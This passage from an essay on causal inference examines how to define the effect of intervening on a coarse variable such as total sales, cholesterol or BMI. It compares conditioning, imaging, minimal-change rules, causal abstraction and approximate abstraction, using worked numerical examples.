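We can check this on Cheryl, whose potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and get migraines. She eats no banana on 74% of days: 2% when she is deficient and 72% when she isn't. Conditioning on "she eats a banana" spreads that 74% over the banana days in proportion to their frequency. Since she is deficient on most banana days, the chance of a migraine is then 0.65. Imaging instead moves the 2% to deficient days with a banana and the 72% to other days with a banana, so she is still deficient on 20% of days. Within each group, days with and without a migraine are equally close, and imaging divides the added probability between them in their usual ratio. The chance of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same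 as we found earlier when a friend makes her eat the banana.

Pearl's reason for the first provision is that he measures similarity by how many mechanisms one would have to disturb to reach a world, not by how much the world looks like ours. Making Cheryl eat a banana takes one disturbance, while making her eat it and also correcting her potassium takes two.

He then extends the formula to "x₂ or x₃", for a variable X with three values. Let Z be the past. Within each group of worlds that share a value z, the excluded worlds give up their probability to the worlds with x₂ or x₃ in proportion to what those already have. This is ordinary conditioning, carried out one group at a time:

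P(y | do(x₂ or x₃)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x₂ or x₃, z)

with the sum running over the values of z. Pearl reads the formula as a description of how someone acts. The agent looks at z, then does x₂ or x₃ at random, in the ratio in which they usually occur when Z = z.

For a coarse variable, imaging in Pearl's form is the conditional rule applied separately to each possible past. In the shop with the campaign, staff who know that no campaign is running would draw from past weeks without one, which gave an expected revenue of 174 for a total of 45. If nobody has recorded anything about the past, all weeks with the right total count as equally close, and staff draw from all of them. The conditional rule left open when to stop adding facts. Under Pearl's form, staff should condition on everything that their action can't affect, although in practice their records will cover far less than that.

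### Two restaurants and two kinds of driver

Pearl tests the extension on an example in which diners have a bad meal at restaurant 1 and complain that they should have told their taxi driver to take them to either of the town's other two restaurants. To evaluate the complaint, we need to know which of the two the driver would have chosen.

Left to themselves, drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, 10% to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3. Conditioning on "2 or 3" gives restaurants 2 and 3 a probability of 0.50 each. But suppose restaurant 3 pays a tenth of the drivers, who take all their customers there, and the other drivers never go to restaurant 3.

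| Type of driver | Share of drivers | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by restaurant 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not paid | 90% | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| All drivers | 100% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The type of driver belongs to the past because the diners' request can't change it, so the rides that would have gone to restaurant 1 must still be made by unpaid drivers. Unpaid drivers who don't go to restaurant 1 always go to restaurant 2, so the whole 0.80 moves there and restaurant 2 ends up with 0.90. If restaurant 2 served good food nine times in ten and restaurant 3 one time in ten, we would calculate the chance of a good dinner as 0.82 if we knew the driver types and 0.50 if we didn't.

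The records can even make the less likely restaurant look more likely. Pearl suggests raising the share of paid drivers to 20%. Restaurant 3 then gets more than twice as many customers as restaurant 2, but if the diners rule out restaurant 1, they have an 80% chance of ending up at restaurant 2. With a definite instruction, such as asking for restaurant 2 by name, the mix of drivers doesn't affect the food the diners should expect.

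He ends with a dialogue between a structural analyst, who works with causal models, and an imaging analyst. The structural analyst says that the original figures don't show how drivers behave when their options shrink from three to two. The imaging analyst answers that a driver who prefers restaurant 2 to restaurant 3 is very unlikely to reverse that preference just because restaurant 1 is no longer an option. The structural analyst accepts this for the sake of argument, but points to the two types of driver. Even if every driver keeps the same preferences, the ratio for the whole town goes from 1:1 to 9:1.

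The imaging analyst considers this sensitivity a virtue. Imaging describes what someone should believe, so a person who believes the story about paid drivers should also believe the 0.90. Someone with no reason to prefer this story to any other conspiracy has no better estimate than 0.50. The analyst also considers causal modellers inconsistent. The probability that one event caused another also depends on hidden mechanisms, and they call it well defined in a complete model and merely unidentified when the data are incomplete. Yet they call the effect of "2 or 3" undefined even when the model is complete.

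The structural analyst replies that it is defined, as an interval. Anyone who wants a single number should model how each driver reacts to having fewer options, and the assumption that ratios in the population stay the same by default is "utterly ad hoc". Pearl leaves the argument there, though his conclusion warns that the extension needs assumptions one may not be prepared to make. (Joyce had pointed out to him that defenders of imaging need not accept the formula for "or" at all, since it presupposes that there is a definite set of closest worlds.)

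Each analyst seems right about a different person. The diners are predicting someone else's choice, so they can treat a driver's habits as facts, and 0.90 is the right answer once they know the types. But if a scrupulous driver hears "anywhere but restaurant 1" and wonders where to go, knowing that drivers like her usually pick restaurant 2 doesn't help her decide. Similarly, an analyst who forecasts what the shop's staff will do with a sales target is predicting a choice, as the diners are, while the staff have to make one, as the driver does. Imaging gives the analyst a method, but staff who used it to choose would only go on as they have before.

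### One soldier or both

Rosella and Sprenger weigh the alternatives in an "or" differently. In their example, a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies. They ask whether the prisoner would have lived if at least one soldier had held fire. Three interventions would make the supposition true: stopping the first soldier, the second, or both.

Each of their soldiers fires with probability 0.9 if the captain signals and 0.1 if he doesn't. The prisoner dies with probability 0.9 if both fire, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The captain signals with probability 0.5, which rises to 0.82 once we learn that the prisoner died. Stopping one particular soldier then gives the prisoner a 0.598 chance of survival, and stopping both gives him a 0.9 chance.

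To combine these figures, Rosella and Sprenger give each intervention a weight in inverse proportion to its distance from the original model. They take the distance from earlier work by Eva, Stern and Hartmann, who count how many relations of influence two models disagree about. Among the four variables there are 12 possible relations of this kind, and the original model has five of them. The captain influences each soldier and the prisoner's death, and each soldier influences the death. Stopping one soldier removes the captain's influence on that soldier, a distance of 1/12. Stopping both removes all three of the captain's influences, a distance of 3/12. The weights are therefore 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the chance of survival is

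(3/7 × 0.598) + (3/7 × 0.598) + (1/7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.64

A plain average would have given 0.70, and keeping only the nearest interventions would have given 0.598. But they think it is implausible to ignore a slightly more distant way of making the supposition true when it changes the mechanisms differently.

Bayesianized imaging gives 0.56 or 0.57 for the same question, depending on which worlds count as closest. This is lower than the result of any of the three interventions. Rosella and Sprenger find it paradoxical that the prisoner would be more likely to die if at least one soldier held fire than if one particular soldier did. They propose a "Convexity Principle", under which the answer must lie between the lowest and highest figures for the separate interventions.

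The figure of 0.56 has a sensible interpretation, although the Convexity Principle sounds obvious. With the soldiers' updated probabilities, both fire in 66.6% of cases, exactly one fires in 18%, and neither does in 15.4%. Suppose somebody stops one soldier when both would fire, and otherwise does nothing because at least one is already holding fire. The prisoner's chance of survival is then 0.666 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.154 × 0.9, or about 0.56. Stopping the first soldier in every case gives the prisoner a better chance, because sometimes the second soldier wasn't going to fire anyway and the prisoner then faces no bullets. The low figure therefore results from intervening only when necessary, which is surely in the spirit of minimal change. The Convexity Principle rules it out because the principle rests on the assumption that somebody intervenes every time.

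Rosella and Sprenger's method gives equal weight to every complete micro-state that realizes a given value of a coarse variable. They consider the supposition that two on-off variables A and B are equal, which is the same problem as Spirtes's pair of switches. Whether both are on or both are off, the intervention fixes both variables and cuts the same relations of influence, so each alternative gets a weight of one half, even if A and B are already equal. By the same reasoning, the two medium combinations of cholesterol get half each, for a risk of 0.45, and in the shop all ways of reaching the target get equal weight. Minimal change, measured this way, becomes the maximum-entropy rule. To give different weights to different sets of sales figures, we need a distance between micro-states rather than between causal models.

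### The smallest change to a sum

If the coarse variable is a sum that must rise by Δ, the changes to its parts, listed in the vector δ, must add up to Δ. A common measure of the change's size is the quadratic form δᵀWδ, where W is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero change a positive size. If W is diagonal, this is a weighted sum of squares, which for two parts is w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂². Giving a part a larger weight makes any change to it count for more.

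Write **1** for a column of ones. At the minimum, a little more of any part must add the same amount to the size of the change, since otherwise we could shift some of the increase to a cheaper part. That condition, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives

2Wδ = λ**1**, and so δ = (λ/2) · W⁻¹**1**

The parts must add up to Δ, which fixes λ/2 at Δ / (**1**ᵀW⁻¹**1**). The smallest change is therefore

δ = W⁻¹**1** · Δ / (**1**ᵀW⁻¹**1**)

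When W is diagonal, each part takes a share of the increase in inverse proportion to its weight.

With equal weights, the shop's ten extra units split into five of each product, revenue rises by 60, and the effect is 6 per unit. Other measures are just as easy to defend. The staff might think that ten extra units matter less for a product that normally sells in large numbers. They might instead measure changes in money, or want to change as few products as possible. The table gives the results for ten extra units, assuming usual sales of 10 units of product 1 and 30 of product 2.

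| Size of a change | Product 1 | Product 2 | Revenue per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared units, equal weights | +5 | +5 | 6 |
| Squared units, each divided by usual sales | +2.5 | +7.5 | 4 |
| Squared units, each divided by observed variance | +1 | +9 | 2.8 |
| Squared change in each product's takings | +0.4 | +9.6 | 2.3 |
| Number of products changed | +10 or 0 | 0 or +10 | 10 or 2 |

The last measure ties the best and worst of these results. Under Lewis's treatment of ties, we can say that revenue would rise by at least 20, which is true either way, but not that it would rise by 100. Adding up the units changed without squaring them is worse still, because every division of the ten units in which neither product falls then has the same size. The effect could be anything from 2 to 10.

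The row with 2.8 gives the conditional rule's answer, and this is no accident. Let Σ be the observed covariance matrix of the parts, and take W = Σ⁻¹. The smallest change is then proportional to Σ**1**, whose entries are the covariances of each part with the total. If α is the list of prices, the effect per unit is

αᵀΣ**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ**1**) = Cov(Y, X) / Var(X)

which is the regression slope. In the shop this measure counts changes in standard deviations. Selling one more of product 1 and nine more of product 2 moves them by one and three standard deviations, for a size of 1 + 9 = 10. Selling five more of each moves them by 5 and 1.67, for a size of about 27.8. A small change, by this standard, is one that takes the shop to a mix that isn't unusual.

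The two rules still treat a particular week differently. Suppose that last week product 1 sold three units more than average and product 2 three fewer, so the total was exactly average. The minimal-change rule adds one unit of product 1 and nine of product 2 to last week's sales, and revenue rises by 28. The conditional rule ignores last week's mix. On average, it puts product 1 one unit above its mean and product 2 nine above, which is two fewer of product 1 than last week and twelve more of product 2, so revenue rises by only 4. If sales follow normal distributions, this difference disappears across all weeks, because using the minimal-change rule to shift every past week to the same total gives exactly the distribution of mixes that the conditional rule draws from.

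Zhu and colleagues also use the division into one and nine, to avoid random draws. It is an example of what they call a "shift intervention", in which one observes what a variable would have been and adds a fixed amount. They illustrate the idea with two patients who were about to receive doses of 1.0 and 1.1. If a doctor adds 0.1 to every dose, the first patient gets the dose the second would have had and, if nothing confounds dose and response, should respond as the second would have. For a total, one also has to say how each extra unit divides among the parts. The derivation above shows that dividing it in proportion to the variances gives the smallest shift when we measure size by the observed variation.

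It also works in reverse. Any division of the increase is the smallest change under some choice of W. Take the odd case from the first section, in which the staff sell five fewer of product 1 and fifteen more of product 2, and revenue falls by 20. This is the smallest change if its size is

5δ₁² + 4δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²

which comes to 50 for that change, 100 for ten more of product 2 alone, and 250 for five more of each. The measure isn't as contrived as it looks. It is the inverse of the covariance matrix for a shop where product 1 has variance 1, product 2 has variance 5 and their covariance is −2, as might happen if customers buy one product in place of the other. In such a shop, weeks with high total sales are typically weeks in which product 1 did badly.

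So the choice of micro-change depends almost entirely on the distance measure, and "change as little as possible" excludes nothing until somebody has chosen one. The inverse covariance has an advantage over equal weights because it doesn't depend on how the shop draws up its stock list. Equal weights do, as the maximum-entropy rule did when the shop listed the two colours of product 1 separately. But the inverse covariance is based on how much sales usually vary, which need not match how hard they are to change. If product 2's sales swing with the weather, their large variance makes a change in them count as small, even though the staff may have no way to change them.

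### A coin on a chessboard

The rule has a further problem that no choice of W reveals. Computer scientists who study how programs should reason about actions have a standard counterexample to minimal change, usually credited to Raymond Reiter. Someone drops a coin onto a chessboard. In the air it touches neither a white square nor a black one, and once it lands it touches at least one of the two. Landing on a single colour changes one fact, while landing across a boundary changes two, so the minimal-change rule implies that the coin will never touch both colours at once. Comparing the sets of changed facts instead of counting them, as Marianne Winslett did in the late 1980s, gives the same result, because the set for landing on both colours contains each of the other two.

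The excluded outcome can easily be the most common one. A coin half as wide as a square must land with its centre in the middle quarter of a square's area to touch only that square. If it falls at random, away from the edge of the board, it touches both colours three times in four. Weighting each outcome by the inverse of its distance, in the style of Rosella and Sprenger, would at least give this outcome some probability. But touching both colours is two facts away and the other two outcomes are each one fact away, so its probability would be only 0.2.

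Tossing a coin raises a similar problem. A coin showing heads already satisfies "heads or tails", so the smallest change is no change, and under this rule a toss would never turn the coin over. *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* avoids this with clauses of the form "a may affect f", which mean that f may be true or false after action a. Someone who knew how the coin lay before the toss then has to look again to know how it landed. Other formal languages join the action's possible effects with "or". *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) compares this to the operation for nondeterministic choice in dynamic logic, a logic of programs.

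A defender of minimal change can say that the chessboard example is unfair, because nobody steers a falling coin. Someone who places the coin by hand and wants to disturb as little as possible could well put it inside one square. This is a fair reply, but it limits the rule to changes that somebody controls closely and wants to keep small. A sales promotion is probably somewhere between a placed coin and a dropped one. The staff decide what to advertise, and customers then buy some of both products whether or not that is the smallest change. The staff could use a "may affect" clause to say that the promotion may change the sales of both products while the prices and everything else stay the same. Minimal change then applies only to the facts that the clause doesn't mention, and the split between the two products has to come from what the staff know about their customers.

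## Requiring every realization to have the same effect

A manager who says that selling ten more units will raise revenue by a certain amount hasn't said which product she means. The conditional and minimal-change rules each supply that detail. The agreement rule leaves it unspecified. If every way of selling ten more units has the same effect on revenue, then "sell ten more units" has that effect; otherwise, it has no definite effect.

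The argument for the rule is that the truth of a claim shouldn't depend on a choice the claim doesn't mention. Someone who hears that lowering total cholesterol to medium prevents heart disease may use whatever diet is available, and one of the two diets in the first section's table raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.8. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, similarly warn against merging X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

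When the rule is satisfied, the choice of underlying change doesn't affect the answer. Suppose both products are priced at 6. Ten extra units then bring in 60 however the staff divide them between the products, so the conditional rule and every version of the minimal-change rule give 6 per unit. The figure is also 6 at the branch in the other town, where sales vary in the opposite pattern. With prices of 10 and 2, the conditional rule gave 2.8 in one shop and 9.2 in the other.

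### Which ways of making the change count

Whether every way of setting X to x has the same effect depends on which ways are counted. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) lets the modeller choose them. Each causal model comes with a set of allowed interventions, which can be much smaller than the set of conceivable ones. In one example, people can darken a room by removing its light bulbs but can't reach the switch, so the model includes only the removal of bulbs.

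They call a coarse model an *exact transformation* of a detailed one if two calculations agree for every allowed intervention i. In one calculation, we carry out i in the detailed model and summarize the result with the aggregation map τ. In the other, we translate i into an intervention ω(i) on the coarse variables, such as "total = 50", and let the coarse model predict the result. Both must give the same probability distribution:

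τ(P(micro-state | do(i))) = P(coarse state | do(ω(i)))

The translation ω must meet two conditions. Every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that the coarse model doesn't contain actions nobody can perform. And if one intervention adds to another in the detailed model, its translation must add to the other's translation in the coarse model. Suppose product 1 always sells 10 units unless someone interferes. Fixing product 2 at 30 sets the total to 40. The staff can then also fix product 1 at 20 while keeping product 2 at 30, and the total becomes 50. But in the coarse model, "total = 50" replaces "total = 40" instead of adding to it, so this translation breaks the second condition.

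Rubenstein and colleagues treat total cholesterol as a failed transformation because raising LDL and raising HDL correspond to the same intervention on the total, and no single prediction fits both. They suggest that this is how the ambiguous manipulations of Spirtes and Scheines arise in general.

The shop can still pass their test if we choose the list of allowed interventions carefully. If the staff can only fix product 1 at 10 units and sell any amount of product 2, revenue is exactly 80 + 2X for every allowed intervention. If they instead fix product 2 at 30 units and vary product 1, revenue is exactly 10X − 240. But if we combine the two lists, a total of 50 can bring in either 180 or 260, so no single equation works. Even adding "leave the shop alone" to the first list rules out 80 + 2X, because ordinary weeks with the same total bring in different amounts. Rubenstein and colleagues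 acknowledge this kind of dependence on the list and point out that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

Listing only a few realizations can be justified. If a supplier rations product 1 to 10 units a week, the staff can only sell more of product 2, and 2 per unit is the right forecast. But the realizations now agree because of the supplier's limit, which the claim "each extra unit brings in 2" doesn't mention. The rule was meant to make the choice of realization irrelevant, yet the result now depends on which ones are listed.

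Beckers and Halpern show that the test is easy to pass when the list of allowed interventions is short enough. Two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible set of background conditions and the only intervention allowed in either is doing nothing. In another example, X₁ causes X₂ in one model, while the two variables are unconnected in the other. The models still count as exact transformations of each other if the interventions allowed in the first set X₁ and those allowed in the second set both variables to the same value. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that remains an exact transformation even after losing one of its causal relationships.

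Two realizations can also produce the same outcome probabilities while affecting individuals differently. Suppose half of all patients respond only to drug A and the other half only to drug B. Giving everyone drug A cures half of them, and so does giving everyone drug B, so "treat the patient" passes the test even though the choice of drug decides whether any particular patient recovers. Beckers and Halpern rule out such cases by requiring a match for every probability distribution over the background conditions, including one that makes the patient's type certain.

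Under their stricter definitions, the modeller can also no longer choose the translation, because the aggregation map determines it. Setting some micro-variables counts as setting X to x only if the micro-states still possible map onto exactly the coarse states in which X is x. The last step removes the list.

| Version | Interventions that must agree | Background conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Those on the modeller's list | One given probability distribution |
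| Uniform transformation | Those on the modeller's list | Every probability distribution |
| Abstraction | Those on the list, translated by the aggregation map | Every probability distribution |
| Strong abstraction | All that the aggregation map can translate | Every probability distribution |

Strong abstraction also requires that we can set the coarse variables to any combination of values. If each coarse variable also summarizes its own separate group of micro-variables, Beckers and Halpern call the abstraction *constructive*, and they expect this kind to be the most useful in practice.

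The shop fails the strong version whenever the prices differ, because moving one unit of sales from one product to the other leaves the total unchanged but changes revenue by the difference in price. For example, selling 10 of product 1 and 30 of product 2 gives a total of 40 and revenue of 160, while selling 20 of each gives the same total and revenue of 240. The coarse model has to predict one revenue for a total of 40 in any given week, so it can't match both.

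The strong version isn't always the right one to require. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, a height and a mass, and a coarse model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone leaves every pair of energies possible, so the aggregation map translates it as doing nothing, even though it changes the energies of the actual object. They exclude this intervention and get an abstraction they consider sensible and useful. Another of their examples has 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. The coarse model counts the votes in each group, and it works because the campaign can choose which advertisements to run but can't set one person's vote. Restrictions like these seem harmless because they come from what people can do or want to ask about. In the shop, though, the staff can usually sell more of either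 product, so a list of allowed interventions that leaves out one product needs a reason.

### Building the coarse variable from its effects

Rather than test a coarse variable that somebody has already chosen, we can construct one that satisfies the rule by design. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put two micro-states in the same group when setting the system to either of them has the same effect:

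m₁ ~ m₂ if P(y | do(M = m₁)) = P(y | do(M = m₂)) for every outcome y

These groups make up the *causal partition*, and the coarse variable C records which group the micro-state belongs to. To carry out do(C = c), an experimenter sets the micro-state to any member of group c, since all members have the same effect by construction. Merging two groups would make C ambiguous, and splitting one would tell us nothing more about effects.

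An example with four micro-states shows why the definition uses interventions and not observed frequencies. The probabilities come from Eberhardt's slides *Causal Macro Variables*, and the mechanism described here is one that produces them. An animal sees an image with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, then responds or doesn't. A horizontal bar adds 2/3 to the probability of a response. A hidden factor, present half the time, adds 1/3 and also causes a vertical bar to appear in the image. The vertical bar itself has no effect on the response.

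| Image | Probability of a response when the image is observed | Probability of a response when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/6 |

In ordinary observation, a vertical bar indicates that the hidden factor is present, so all four images predict different response rates. When an experimenter chooses the image, the choice does not affect the hidden factor, which is still present half the time and adds 1/6 to the response rate on average. The four images therefore form two groups, with and without a horizontal bar. Setting the horizontal bar to "present" gives a response rate of 5/6 whether or not the experimenter also draws a vertical bar.

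Observed frequencies can still help find the causal groups. Eberhardt's slides give a theorem that, under certain assumptions about the variables and the confounding, the causal groups almost never split a group found from observation alone. In the example, each causal group is a union of two observed groups. A researcher with thousands of noisy images could therefore sort them by observed response rate and run one experiment for each of the four observed groups, instead of testing every image.

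Chalupka and colleagues tested the construction on a simulated population of 100 neurons. With probability 0.8, half of the neurons fired together in a pulse after a horizontal bar, and with the same probability they fired in a 30 Hz rhythm after a vertical bar. The other half fired in a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. From 10,000 images and their responses, the algorithm recovered four kinds of image and four kinds of response without any advance description of either. It also disregarded the second rhythm, which a method that grouped responses by similarity would have treated as important. The test was favourable because Chalupka and colleagues knew the relevant features and made sure that the images covered them evenly.

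The construction guarantees agreement, but the variable it produces may not be the one we asked about. In the shop, it groups sales figures by revenue, so 10 of product 1 and 30 of product 2 belong with 80 of product 2 alone, since both bring in 160. The coarse variable is then revenue itself, and the claim that raising it by 100 raises revenue by 100 is trivial. In the cholesterol table, all four combinations have different risks, so the causal partition merges none of them. Eberhardt calls total cholesterol "over-aggregated" and says it can't be described as a cause of heart disease, though he would accept it as one if HDL and LDL had the same effect.

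The groups also depend on which outcomes we care about. Suppose the staff want to predict both revenue and shelf space, and every unit takes up the same space. Two mixes now belong together only if they have the same revenue and the same total. No two different mixes meet both conditions, so each mix is in a group by itself. Ignoring part of the outcome makes the groups larger. If the researchers in the neuron simulation recorded only whether a pulse occurred, vertical bars would stop mattering and the four kinds of image would reduce to two.

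### How demanding the rule is for sums

For linear systems, we can say exactly what the rule requires. Suppose the coarse variable is a weighted sum of its parts, X = Σ αⱼXⱼ, with nonzero weights, and each unit of part j adds βⱼ to the outcome Y. If the parts change by amounts dⱼ that raise X by one unit, then Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1 and Y changes by Σ βⱼdⱼ.

Suppose the whole change goes into part j. That part must rise by 1/αⱼ, and Y changes by βⱼ/αⱼ. Since we could have chosen any other part, agreement requires this ratio to be the same number c for all of them, so

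βⱼ = c · αⱼ for every part j

The condition is also sufficient, because Y then changes by Σ βⱼdⱼ = c · Σ αⱼdⱼ = c however the change is divided among the parts, even if some parts fall. Tsao and colleagues call this *proportional aggregation* and think it makes the claim to have a meaningful aggregate "close to trivial".

In the shop, every unit has weight 1, so the prices must be equal. Management could meet the requirement by counting each unit of product 1 as five units, but this weighted total is revenue divided by two. The schooling example from Tsao and colleagues is harder to fix because nobody knows the right weights. Years of education differ in subject as well as level, so the rule would also require a year of accountancy to raise wages by as much as a year of music.

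The condition isn't trivial when the effect depends only on the total. The strain on a lift's cable depends on the combined weight of the passengers, so adding 80 kilograms has the same effect whoever gets in. Years of education would meet the condition for wages if employers looked only at the number of years on a CV. Tsao and colleagues allow for this when they say that proportional aggregation covers effects that pass through the total. Saying that only the total matters is a substantial claim about how a lift or a labour market works, and someone who makes it about wages has to explain why employers don't care what people studied.

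Combining outcomes can also make the condition easier to meet. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a result for a model that averages many causes and many effects, in which each cause only needs to have the same combined influence on all the effects. Suppose everyone who buys product 1 spends 5 at the counter and 1 in the shop's café, while everyone who buys product 2 spends 2 at the counter and 4 in the café. Ten extra units then bring in 60 altogether, however the staff divide them, although the counter's share could be anything from 20 to 50 even if neither product's sales fall. (If there are n causes and m effects, and each cause adds a to the effects combined, raising the average cause by one unit raises the average effect by an/m. That is the coefficient Beckers and Halpern use, and it is correct. The original theorem has a/m.)

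### Answers when the realizations disagree

Most coarse variables fail the strict test, and reporting only "no definite effect" leaves out what we know about them. In Pearl's taxi example, the structural analyst instead gives an interval whose endpoints are the effect of going to restaurant 2 and the effect of going to restaurant 3.

In the shop, the effect per extra unit is 2 + 8d, where d is the share of the increase that comes from product 1. If the staff can only add sales, d lies between 0 and 1, so the effect lies between 2 and 10. This range is enough for a manager who only wants to know whether revenue will rise. But if the staff may cut one product to sell more of the other, d can be any number and the effect has no limits. Selling 100 more of product 1 and 90 fewer of product 2 raises the total by ten and revenue by 820, which is 82 per extra unit. Selling 90 fewer of product 1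 and 100 more of product 2 also raises the total by ten, but lowers revenue by 700.

Real shops can't sell a negative number of units, which puts some limit on such exchanges. If the shop now sells 10 of product 1 and 30 of product 2, and the manager wants Δ more units in total, the effect per extra unit lies between

2 − 80/Δ and 10 + 240/Δ

The lower end is reached if the shop switches entirely to product 2, and the upper end if it switches entirely to product 1. For ten extra units the interval is −6 to 34. For one extra unit it is −78 to 250, because the staff could change the shop's whole product mix even for an order that small. The interval approaches 2 to 10 only for very large orders, where the new sales outweigh any change the staff could make to the old ones.

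A single unusual realization can also make an interval much wider. A shop might sell a thousand products priced at about 5 each and one priced at 500 that sells once a year. The interval for an extra unit then extends to 500, even though nobody expects the staff to meet a sales target by selling that product.

An interval can also be too narrow. Each of the two drugs cures half of the patients, so the interval between their effects contains only 50%. But a doctor who can tell which patients respond to which drug will cure everyone, and one who has the two groups reversed will cure no one. Pearl's interval holds for the diners if the food doesn't depend on who drives them. In general, choosing the realization based on the circumstances can produce results outside the range of the separate realizations, so we need to compute the interval over all the policies someone might follow.

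Another way to relax the rule is to let the realizations disagree by a stated amount. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) considers every allowed intervention on the micro-state under every set of background conditions, and measures how far the coarse model's prediction is from the coarse description of the actual outcome. If the largest such error is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction. When α is zero, this is the exact rule.

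If the shop's staff can only add sales, ten extra units bring in between 20 and 100. A coarse model that predicts 60 has the smallest possible worst-case error, which is 40. For a hundred extra units, the smallest possible worst-case error rises to 400. If the staff can also cut sales without limit, no finite α bounds the error.

Beckers and colleagues think that useful models are usually approximate, and they illustrate this with the climate of the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and others had earlier learned coarse wind and temperature variables from detailed maps, and one state of the temperature variable corresponded to the weather pattern El Niño. They wanted a variable whose effect stayed the same however someone realized a change in the winds. The learned model gave informative predictions but met this aim only approximately, so a variable designed to satisfy the rule may not satisfy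 it exactly when researchers learn the variable from data.

Beckers and colleagues recognize that the worst case can be a poor guide. We could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody means that by setting the thermostat. A heater with a fan usually spreads the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore introduce an *intervention distribution*, which serves as the realization distribution, and replace the worst error over the realizations with the expected error.

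The model with the smallest expected error can differ from the model with the smallest worst error. Suppose the staff meet an order for ten extra units in one of two ways. Nine times in ten they add one unit of product 1 and nine of product 2, which brings in 28. Otherwise they add ten of product 1, which brings in 100. A model that predicts 28 has an expected error of 7.2 but a worst error of 72. A model that predicts 64 has the smallest possible worst error, 36, but it is wrong by that amount every time.

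The expected error is the better measure for forecasting what this shop will do. But it depends on how the staff usually respond, and the agreement rule was supposed to make that irrelevant. With different staff, the same coarse model could have a much larger expected error even if the prices stayed the same.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, go further by building the distribution into the coarse model. They call the agreement rule the "abstract invariance condition" and argue that researchers usually assume it without being able to check it. It is also likely to fail when someone compresses detailed data, such as an image, into a few numbers, since any discarded detail that affects a later variable violates it. They want coarse models that still make sense when it fails.

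Xia and Bareinboim's main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Two of the plans are cheap, but one of these leads to an accepted claim 90% of the time and the other only 10%. If a data scientist records plans only as "cheap" or "expensive", the resulting coarse variable fails the agreement rule. Their solution, a *projected abstraction*, splits the plan into a part that the coarse model keeps (whether it is cheap) and a part that it drops (which cheap plan it is). The dropped part becomes randomness in the equation for whether the company accepts the claim. Setting the plan to "cheap" is then a definite action in the coarse model, but it corresponds to a random draw between the two cheap plans in the detailed model.

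The result depends on the probabilities in that draw. The first company gives 40% of its customers the good cheap plan and 10% the bad one, and the second company does the reverse. If each company keeps its usual ratio, the probability of an accepted claim after setting the plan to "cheap" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. Each company has half of the customers, so the overall probability is 0.5. Pearl's version of imaging would give the same figure if the choice of company came first.

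Xia and Bareinboim also tested projected abstractions on images and report that the method kept causal inference manageable and produced high-quality samples even after extreme compression. This is good evidence that a coarse model can be useful without satisfying the agreement rule. But realistic samples only show that the model has learned how the discarded detail usually varies, and a person who sets the coarse variable may choose that detail differently. At the first insurance company, 0.74 is a sensible forecast for customers who ask for a cheap plan and take whichever one they get. For customers who pick the plan themselves, the probability is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the plan.

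## Refusing a default and stating the intervention

A customer who asks about her chances with "a cheap plan" can get a definite answer by saying which of the two cheap plans she means. Some researchers would handle every ambiguous instruction this way, with the analyst reporting the ambiguity and the person who asked resolving it. In the shop, the staff would not forecast revenue until the manager named a product.

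### The dispute over obesity

Epidemiologists have argued about this for years, often using obesity as the example. They usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. BMI is a coarse variable because it counts a kilogram of fat the same as a kilogram of muscle. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality don't estimate a meaningful causal effect. Their reasons, quoted in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018), were that the studies don't specify which interventions on BMI they compare, and that different interventions may lead to different mortality even if they give the same person the same BMI. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) reports that Hernán summed up the general position in a 2014 talk by saying that causal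 questions are well defined when interventions are well specified.

Hernán and Taubman's argument concerns consistency, the assumption that a person whose BMI is in fact x has the outcome they would have had if somebody had set their BMI to x. This makes sense only if setting it to x would have led to one outcome. Suppose a man with a BMI of 32 would live to 82 if he lowered it to 25 by exercising, but to 76 if he did so by liposuction. Then the question "how long would he live with a BMI of 25?" has two answers, and a comparison with people who have always had a BMI of 25 may give a third.

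Hernán also argues on practical grounds that estimating an effect that isn't well defined is of little use, because scientists can't relate the resulting figure to a mechanism and policymakers can't turn it into an effective intervention. Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote this argument to criticize it.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues read this school of epidemiology as interested only in interventions that people can carry out, and they object that what people can carry out changes over time. Researchers regarded high cholesterol as a cause of cardiovascular disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it. VanderWeele and others replied that an intervention has to be well defined but needn't be feasible. These requirements are different. "Lose ten kilograms" is feasible but vague, which is the problem with coarse variables. Pearl imagines nature increasing the fat content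 of a particular muscle by one per cent, which is precise but which no doctor could do.

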